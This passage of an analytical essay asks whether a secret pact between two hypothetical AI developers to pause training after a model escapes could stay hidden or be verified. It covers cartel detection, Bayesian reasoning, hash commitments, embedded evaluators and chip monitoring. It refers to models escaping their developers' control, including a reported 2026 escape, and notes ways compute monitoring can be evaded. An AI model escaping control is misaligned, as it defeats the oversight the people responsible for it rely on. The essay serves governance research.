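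Whistleblower laws offer limited protection to an employee who reports the letter. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of that law. A promise to stop after an escape is hardly a danger, so the employee might have to show that the letter contradicted Alder's published safety policy. The federal Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act of 2020 fits better because it protects employees who report criminal antitrust offences to the government or to their managers. Neither law does much for someone who goes straight to a newspaper. Even with legal protection, many employees who worry about AI would be glad that the letter existed, and would be more likely to speak up if Alder broke it.

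Discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, has exposed this kind of promise before. From the mid-2000s, Apple, Google and other technology companies secretly agreed not to approach one another's employees with job offers. The Justice Department investigated and settled with six companies in 2010. Employees then sued, and discovery produced emails in which Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, asked a colleague to share the rules verbally to avoid "a paper trail over which we can be sued later". Four of the companies eventually paid $415 million.

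The engineers in that case could not have detected the agreement themselves, because its effect on them was that some recruiters did not call. A promise not to train a model is similarly hard to detect, because its effect is also that something does not happen.

A lawsuit about something else can also expose dealings between rivals. In October 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, testified in Elon Musk's suit over the company's conversion to a for-profit business. He said OpenAI's board had discussed a merger with Anthropic in November 2023, just after dismissing Sam Altman. Outsiders cannot rely on such disclosures, however. Anyone suing over the letter itself would need some evidence of an agreement before discovery began, as the plaintiffs in *Buist* are finding.

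Filings will probably reveal the least, because companies describe risks in general terms and may leave the letter out. A listed company might report lower training spending for a quarter, but investors would see the figure months later and without an explanation.

### Why a party might confess

Competition authorities run leniency programmes that spare the first cartel member to confess. In the United States, a qualifying company and its cooperating employees avoid criminal prosecution, and the company can limit what it owes customers to the actual damage. The European Commission exempted Daimler from a fine in the diesel case on similar terms.

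Alder and Birch would normally risk prosecution by exposing each other, but leniency removes that risk for whichever confesses first. If Birch catches Alder cheating, it can confess and leave Alder to face prosecution. That threat might help keep Alder honest. But Alder can also confess first. After a model escapes, the company that is ahead has a strong reason to do so, because confessing would let it avoid prosecution and get out of a promise that had just become a burden.

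A change of leadership can also bring a hidden promise to light. American rules require a company to report promptly once it discovers the offence, which generally means once its board or lawyers learn of it. If Alder's board dismissed its chief executive and then found the letter, its lawyers would probably advise it to call the Justice Department before Birch did. Outsiders might still have to wait, since the department keeps applications confidential while it investigates.

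### What a pause looks like from outside

If nobody reveals the promise, outsiders can only watch the companies' behaviour, which will look normal until the trigger occurs. Even then, a pause in training is hard to observe. Alder could use the idle chips to serve customers, so its data centres would use about as much electricity as before. Analysts who overestimated the computing used to train finished Claude models are unlikely to notice that a training run has stopped for a few weeks.

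Release dates are easier to observe but harder to interpret. A company that stops training in March may release its next model in September instead of July, and it could blame the delay on safety tests, a shortage of chips or a disappointing result. Job advertisements would show even less, because a company that expects to resume soon has no reason to stop hiring.

A pause by both companies at once is more informative. How much more depends on how often such pauses would happen without a pact. To apply Bayes' rule, an observer multiplies the initial odds of a pact by how many times likelier such a pause is with a pact than without one.

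Suppose an observer starts with a 5% probability that Alder and Birch have a secret pact, or odds of 1 to 19. Both then delay their next models in the same month. The observer thinks this has a 40% chance of happening under a pact and a 10% chance otherwise, so the odds rise fourfold to 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%. Next, both chief executives start to praise restraint in public, which the observer thinks is five times as likely under a pact. If this sign is independent of the delay, the odds become 20 to 19, a probability of about 51%.

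The result depends heavily on the 5% starting estimate, for which nobody has good data. An observer who started at 1% would reach only 17% after seeing both signs.

### The trouble with a shared shock

Whether the two signs are independent matters even more. Suppose that a serious accident at another company is widely reported. Alder and Birch would both have a reason to delay, and their chief executives would have a reason to speak about restraint, with or without a pact. If the speeches now have a 90% chance under a pact and an 80% chance without one, they would raise the observer's estimate from 17% to only 19%, instead of to 51%. The delay would be weaker evidence too, so even 17% would be too high.

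In a real example from 12 September 2026, the leaders of four rival developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz reported. An observer might start with a 5% probability of a pact, treat each of the three replies to Amodei as independent evidence, and judge each three times as likely if there was a pact. The odds of a pact would then be 27 to 19, a probability of 59%.

But the replies shared a cause. Musk, Altman and Hassabis had all just seen a prominent essay by a competitor, and Mills (2026), in *Slowing AI Development Backed by OpenAI After 2026 Breach*, traces the call for a slowdown to the escape of OpenAI's models in July. After such an incident, a leader who rejected the essay would have looked reckless. If each reply was 90% likely with a pact and 80% likely without one, all three together would raise the probability of a pact from 5% to only 7%. These percentages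 are guesses, but the size of the drop shows how misleading it is to count four statements as four independent pieces of evidence.

According to an Associated Press story on the suit, the plaintiffs in *Buist* trace the coordination further back, to the July staff statement, which mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The statement is poor evidence of a pact, because one would expect companies to face that pressure if they had no agreement. The private contacts between OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are better evidence because they happened before the essay, which therefore cannot explain them, but they don't show whether anyone promised to stop.

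Observers can partly correct for a shared shock by comparing Alder and Birch with a third company, Cedar, that saw the same news. If Cedar also delays its model, the accident probably explains the delays. A pact becomes more likely if Cedar carries on while Alder and Birch stop within thirty days and restart in the same week.

The comparison also shows that the first premise makes a hidden promise harder for outsiders to detect. A public trigger helps the parties because neither can deny that it has occurred, but it also gives both of them an innocent reason to act. Germany's surrender freed Stalin's armies in Europe, so he had ordinary reasons to move some of them whether or not he meant to attack Japan. A private trigger gives outsiders no such explanation. If a model escaped at Alder and nobody outside the two companies heard of it, Birch would have no obvious reason to stop training,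 and a pause there would be much more suspicious.

### How long cartels stay hidden

Economists have tried to measure how quickly authorities catch secret agreements between companies. Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard (1991) studied 184 American price-fixing cases and estimated that a cartel had at most a 13% to 17% chance of getting caught in a given year. Emmanuel Combe, Constance Monnier and Renaud Legal (2008) applied a similar method to European cases and arrived at about 13%.

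If 15% of the remaining secret pacts were exposed each year, 44% (0.85^5) would stay secret for five years. Half would be exposed in a little over four years.

These estimates almost certainly exaggerate the risk, because they come from cartels that authorities caught and leave out those that ended undetected or are still running. Suppose authorities never catch half of all cartels and have a 15% chance each year of catching each of the others. A researcher who studied only the caught cartels would expect 44% of all cartels to survive five years undetected, when the true figure would be 72%. Peter Ormosi (2014) tried to correct for this with a method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. He concluded that European authorities discovered less than a fifth of the companies that took part in cartels.

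A secret contingent commitment should also be harder to detect than a price-fixing cartel before its trigger occurs. A cartel overcharges its customers every day, and some of them complain, whereas the letter between Alder and Birch changes nothing until a model escapes. But few industries attract as many reporters as AI does or have as many employees who publicly criticise their own companies. A 15% annual chance of detection still looks too high before the trigger, though it could be too low afterwards.

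### How many people can keep the secret

The risk of a leak depends heavily on how many people know the secret. Suppose each insider has a 1% chance of revealing it in any year, independently of the others. With *n* insiders, the chance that at least one reveals it within a year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| People who know | Chance of a leak within one year | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 10% |
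| 20 | 18% | 63% |
| 200 | 87% | Over 99% |

The 1% is an assumption, and real insiders differ from one another and don't act independently. The parties choose people they trust, and those people often stay silent or talk for the same reasons. The agreement on job offers lasted about four years, although Google gave its recruiters a list of companies whose staff they must not call. If 200 people had known and each had a 1% chance of talking per year, the chance of the agreement lasting that long would have been well under one in a thousand. Either fewer people understood what the list meant, or each was much less than 1% likely to talk in a year.

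Fewer people need to know about a secret promise if those who carry it out aren't told of it. The crews who dismantled the Jupiters in Turkey knew that the missiles were going but not that Kennedy had promised Khrushchev to remove them. If Alder's chief executive ordered a pause for a "safety review", hundreds of employees would know about the pause, but perhaps only two people would know about the promise behind it.

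The promise may not work if only two people know about it. Alder's testers need to know that an escape is worth reporting to the top, Birch needs some way to check that Alder has stopped, and someone else must know about the letter in case a signatory leaves. With lawyers and a few directors, the total could easily reach twenty. If each person had a 1% chance of revealing the secret each year, it would be more likely than not to come out within five years.

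A leak also helps only if the people who receive it believe it. Nishihara's first warning reached Tokyo on 7 June 1945, two months before the attack, and the government kept to its plan. Like Japan's navy minister, a journalist with a copy of the letter and denials from both chief executives would be relying on a single source who might have a motive to deceive. But the letter would be much easier to believe if Alder and Birch had just stopped training in the same week, and it would explain the pause.

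## How parties could prove a hidden promise and its performance

Verification means establishing, with the parties' cooperation, what they promised and whether they kept it. Alder and Birch could show that the letter is genuine much more easily than a journalist with a leaked copy, because they have the original and their own records. They would want verification for themselves as well as for the public, since Birch will not stop training for long unless it knows that Alder has stopped too.

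The fifth premise of the argument from Yalta is that performance was unmistakable. The Americans did not need inspectors to find out whether Stalin had attacked Japan, but a pause in training is much harder to see.

Suppose Alder and Birch stop training in June and publish the letter to explain why. A sceptic could doubt that they signed it before the model escaped, that any model escaped, or that they have stopped.

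| What the parties must prove | Evidence in 1945 | Evidence for the letter |
|---|---|---|
| They made the promise before the trigger | The signed paper in Roosevelt's safe | A sealed pledge |
| The trigger occurred | World news | Alder's test records, if an outsider can check them |
| They did what they promised | A Soviet army in Manchuria | Evaluators, computing records or checks on chips |

### Sealing the text

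To fix the text and date of their promise without revealing it, Alder and Birch would:

1. Write out the whole promise, including the trigger, the act and the deadlines.
2. Add a random number 256 binary digits long.
3. Put the text and the number through a cryptographic hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing one comma in the document gives a completely different hash.
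4. Sign the hash and publish it with the date.
5. Reveal the text and the number later, so that anyone can hash them again and compare the results.

A good seal is "hiding", meaning nobody can work out the text from the hash, and "binding", meaning nobody can later produce a different text with the same hash.

Without the random number, the seal may not hide much. Suppose Cedar obtains a draft of the letter with blanks for the companies, the trigger, the act and the deadline. If there are 15 possible pairs of companies, 50 triggers, 20 acts and 365 deadlines, Cedar has about 5.5 million versions to try. A laptop could hash them all in a few minutes and find the one that matches the seal. With the random number, Cedar would also have to guess that number from about 10⁷⁷ possibilities.

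Binding matters because a dishonest company might prepare a strict letter and a lenient one with the same hash, then reveal whichever suited it. With a 256-bit hash, finding such a pair by trial and error takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which would take a machine making a billion billion attempts a second roughly ten trillion years. But researchers sometimes find shortcuts, and have produced two different PDF files with the same hash under an older function, SHA-1. The companies could protect themselves by combining two hash functions, so that a cheat would have to defeat both.

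The signatures may fail sooner than the hash. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December 2026, announced that the two companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not say which algorithms were affected. If someone can forge Birch's signature by 2030, Birch could deny having signed a seal dated 2026.

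The new American post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not share those weaknesses, but new designs can have weaknesses of their own. In July Anthropic described an attack, found with its model Claude Mythos Preview, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme also designed to withstand quantum computers. No working system was at risk. Alder and Birch could sign with two unrelated schemes and print the hash in a newspaper, so that proof of the date would not depend on either signature.

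The companies could publish the hash in the small ads without explaining what it was for. This would fix the date of a wholly secret promise, and they could prove the promise years later. Robert Kennedy refused to put the Jupiter promise on paper because letters can become public. A hash can become public without harming anyone, although someone still has to keep the text.

A fixed date is less useful when the trigger is private. If Alder's model escaped on 1 March, the companies could seal the letter on the 5th and report the escape on the 10th. Outsiders would think the promise came before its trigger, when it came after.

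### Pledges nobody opens and pledges nobody seals

A sound seal can also mislead outsiders, because they read only the pledges that someone opens. Alder could seal one pledge to stop training after an escape and another to continue, then open the one that matched what it did. It would need only 32 sealed pledges, one for each combination of answers, to appear to have predicted the answers to five yes-or-no questions.

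A registry could prevent this by listing every seal under the company's name, so that readers would see all 32, and by setting a compulsory opening date. Without that date, a pledge whose trigger never occurred might stay sealed forever. The registry would need its own copy of the text and the random number, because Alder could otherwise avoid opening a pledge by claiming to have lost them.

Anthropic (2026) already keeps a similar list on its vulnerability disclosure dashboard, for flaws its models find in other people's software. On 2 November the list contained 7,349 hashes. Each entry begins as a hash and a date, and Anthropic adds the details when the period for private disclosure ends. If it withdraws an entry, the hash and date remain.

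The company had used such seals in April, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to dig.watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, it promised to release the details once patches were in place. By November it knew of patches for 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported, so a registry that opened each entry only after its triggering event could keep most entries closed for a long time.

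The way the dashboard dates entries would make it a poor registry for promises. Anthropic takes the dates from its own records and acknowledges that a date can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. That may be good enough for software flaws, but when a pledge has to predate an event, someone other than the parties should record the date.

A registry cannot list an agreement that nobody submits. Alder and Birch could seal a promise to stop and then sign a second letter cancelling it. If Kennedy had sealed his memorandum denying a deal over Turkey, the seal would have proved that he wrote it in October 1962, but the memorandum would still have been false. Companies could add a clause stating that they have no other agreement. If a side letter ever came out, it would then prove that they had lied, but the clause would not help anyone find the letter.

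### An escrow for North Korea

Arms-control declarations may be incomplete because a government that is willing to declare all its weapons sites eventually may not want to give an enemy a list of targets before they have agreed on anything. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposes a solution and applies it to North Korea.

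The proposal lays a grid of 151,200 points over a map of North Korea. The government would seal an entry for every point, either describing a site or stating that nothing is there. Only 100 to 200 sites are expected, so almost all the entries would report nothing. Sealing those entries too would commit the government to an answer about every point on the map.

North Korea would then hash the entries' hashes in pairs, hash the results in pairs, and continue until one hash was left, which it would publish. To open a single entry later, it would reveal the entry and 18 hashes, so that inspectors could recompute the published hash without learning about any other place. An entry can also have layers, so that the government reveals a site's location first and the number of warheads just before an inspection.

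Each entry contains a random number from North Korea, which keeps the entry's contents hidden, and another from the inspectors, which proves that North Korea made the entry after receiving that number. Publishing the final hash proves that the entry existed by the day of publication, so North Korea must have made it between those two dates.

If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it would name the grid point and North Korea would open that entry. If the entry listed the site, inspectors could visit it later as planned. If the entry was blank, North Korea would have to allow a special inspection.

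Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, extend the idea from places to individual warheads. Whenever a warhead moved or changed status, its owner would add a new sealed entry linked to the previous one, along with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the change obeyed the treaty's rules without revealing the change itself. The system combines an American hash function with a Russian one, so neither country has to trust the other's. A team that included Perry and Zhukov showed a prototype to the State Department in 2023.

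The mathematics can prove that the sealed records follow the rules, but not that they are true. Perry and Zhukov argue that both governments have good reasons to keep accurate inventories, because errors could lead to a lost or stolen warhead and foreign intelligence might expose a fake database. An AI company that kept a training run out of its own records would face less danger.

Developers could borrow the idea of sealing blank entries. Six developers form 15 pairs, and each pair could seal an entry every year, leaving it blank if they had no agreement. But the escrow for North Korea depends on satellites that might spot an undeclared site and give inspectors a reason to challenge a blank entry. Satellites can't detect an undeclared letter, so developers would have much less reason to fear being caught if they signed a false blank entry.

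### Who keeps the text until it opens

A registry needs someone to hold the texts. A government office could punish companies that tried to withdraw, but a new government might open the texts early. An auditor could better judge whether the trigger had occurred, but might depend on the companies for its income. The companies could rely less on any one holder by splitting the random number among three holders so that any two could open the seal.

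*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, suggests a website that would hold the names of individual researchers who pledge to stop working on AI capabilities for a set number of months. The pledge would take effect if enough colleagues at every frontier developer made the same one. The suggested list has seven developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. The proposal doesn't specify how many signatures or months, and would begin with a survey of what researchers might accept.

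The website would publish a running total of signatures for each company under a disguised name, and would release the signatories' names only when every company had reached the threshold. The public would know the promise and its trigger but not who had made it, which is almost the reverse of Yalta. Researchers who feared dismissal could sign without being exposed alone. Losing a job is a serious risk for foreign staff in the United States, some of whom would have 60 days to find a new visa sponsor.

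The proposal's main practical problem, which it does not solve, is how the website can confirm that each person works for the company they name without alerting that company. The website could send a message to a work email address, but employers can monitor those, and according to the proposal there is probably no risk-free way to check. Without a check, a few pranksters could invent enough signatories to trigger a walkout, but checking would leave the website holding a list of names that employers would want to see.

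Researchers must also be able to withdraw, at least when they change jobs. But everyone could see from the running totals when the threshold was near, and people who had signed mainly to make a point might then withdraw. Every company must reach the threshold, which adds to the difficulty, because too few signatures at one of the seven would release the researchers at the other six. The proposal still needed someone to run it.

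### Checking whether the trigger occurred

Alder's test records are the obvious evidence that a model escaped, but Birch would have to trust that Alder had handed over all of them. An evaluator inside Alder could check whether any were missing. Even then, an honest company and an evaluator with good access can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

This happened with Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

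METR had read a private version of the report, which was less certain than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version added that exceeding a factor of 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. If Alder had promised to stop at a doubling, Birch would have concluded from the public report that Alder did not have to stop yet, while Alder's managers would have known that the odds of having reached a doubling were nearly even.

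An evaluator may also find a company's conclusion poorly supported without being able to say what the right one is. METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too few respondents and overly coarse questions. Birch could not have treated this criticism of the evidence as proof that a threshold had been crossed. The companies could avoid this dispute by agreeing to let the evaluator decide whether a threshold has been crossed.

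### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in making any commitment to slow down verifiable, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. METR's team had six people with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

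METR's largest assessment so far ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. They held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the assessment but did not pay METR.

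That is about half a year of work for one person. A team with those data should be able to tell whether a big training run has stopped, but it could easily miss a small run under another project's name. It would have little chance of finding a letter in the chief executive's private files.

Readers outside Anthropic have to take much of METR's work on trust. For METR's September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. By November METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said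 it did so because this evidence could help other developers move faster.

Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic about the removals. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give even the committee the full report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

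The same arrangement would suit two rivals quite well. Birch needs a trustworthy person to tell it each week whether Alder is still holding back. It does not need Alder's training data, which Alder would refuse to show it anyway. In the repeated game between the companies, if an evaluator raised the share of breaches noticed from a quarter to nine-tenths, the required discount factor would fall from 0.80 to 0.53. Perfectly patient companies would then need to expect about two more rounds of rivalry instead of five.

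The evaluator would have to work inside both companies, and either company could expel the evaluator's team. Anthropic gives access voluntarily. In November, Amodei proposed making embedded evaluators part of federal or other legislation on frontier AI. That could make it harder for a company to expel a team when it had something to hide.

### Counting chips and computing time

Alder could also give Birch daily records of what its chips had done. To stop Alder from preparing a month of records in advance, Birch could send a new random number every morning for Alder to include in that day's sealed record. Once Alder had published the record's hash, it could not alter the record. But it could still leave out a data centre or describe a training run as something else.

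*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much stricter checks for a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and monitor how their owners use them. They would combine sales records, electricity use, intelligence, surprise inspections and whistleblowers to find hidden chips.

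A company needs little hardware to reach the 10²⁴ limit. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 1,000 of them would do about 10²⁴ in thirty days. A developer with 100,000 such chips could therefore do a training run of that size during the pause with 1% of them.

Random checks of a company's chips could catch it training a new model. If 1% of the chips are being used for the training, an inspector who checks 100 chips at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one of them, and one who checks 300 has a 95% chance. This requires a complete list of the chips and a reliable way to tell what each is doing. A company could evade the checks by renting chips that are not on the list.

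Monitors would also have to establish whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one, which is difficult. Reinforcement learning makes it harder because training involves running the model, so much of the computing resembles serving customers. If the promise covered only large pretraining runs, Alder could meet its exact terms and continue improving its models.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that some developments in AI could make robust monitoring impossible. They would also restrict research itself, using interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. Two companies with a private letter could not call on intelligence agencies or demand a chip maker's sales records. They could use inspections and interviews, but visits from a rival's inspectors would raise questions among their own staff.

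### When an evaluator knows

Everyone who held the Yalta text in 1945 worked for one of the three governments that had signed it. An evaluator or regulator is an outsider, so a promise that either knows about is not secret in quite the same way. How much this matters depends on what the outsider can do with the information.

An evaluator who had to keep everything confidential would most resemble one of the officials at Yalta. METR's terms with Anthropic are looser. If a finding about Alder depended on the letter and Alder removed that finding from the published report, an evaluator on those terms could say that something important was missing. Readers would then know that something existed but not what it was, much as with a sealed pledge. An evaluator who said nothing would be publishing reports on Alder's safety plans while hiding a promise that could override them.

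A regulator could also forbid the agreement, tolerate it or make it a legal requirement. If the law required it, the companies would no longer be relying on each other's self-interest. The promise would then be closer to confidential regulation, though the public might still know nothing about it.

More people would also know about the promise. With six evaluators at each company, the number would rise from two signatories to fourteen people. At the same 1% annual risk per person, the chance of a leak within five years would be about 51%, compared with 10% for the signatories alone.

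The companies could avoid most of this by having evaluators verify the pause without telling them about the promise. If evaluators at every frontier developer published a monthly statement of whether the company was training a new model, Birch could read Alder's statement like anyone else, just as Truman could have learned of the Soviet attack from a newspaper. Measures meant to make developers more open would then make a secret promise between two of them easier to enforce. But the statements would also show everyone else that Alder and Birch had stopped in the same month.
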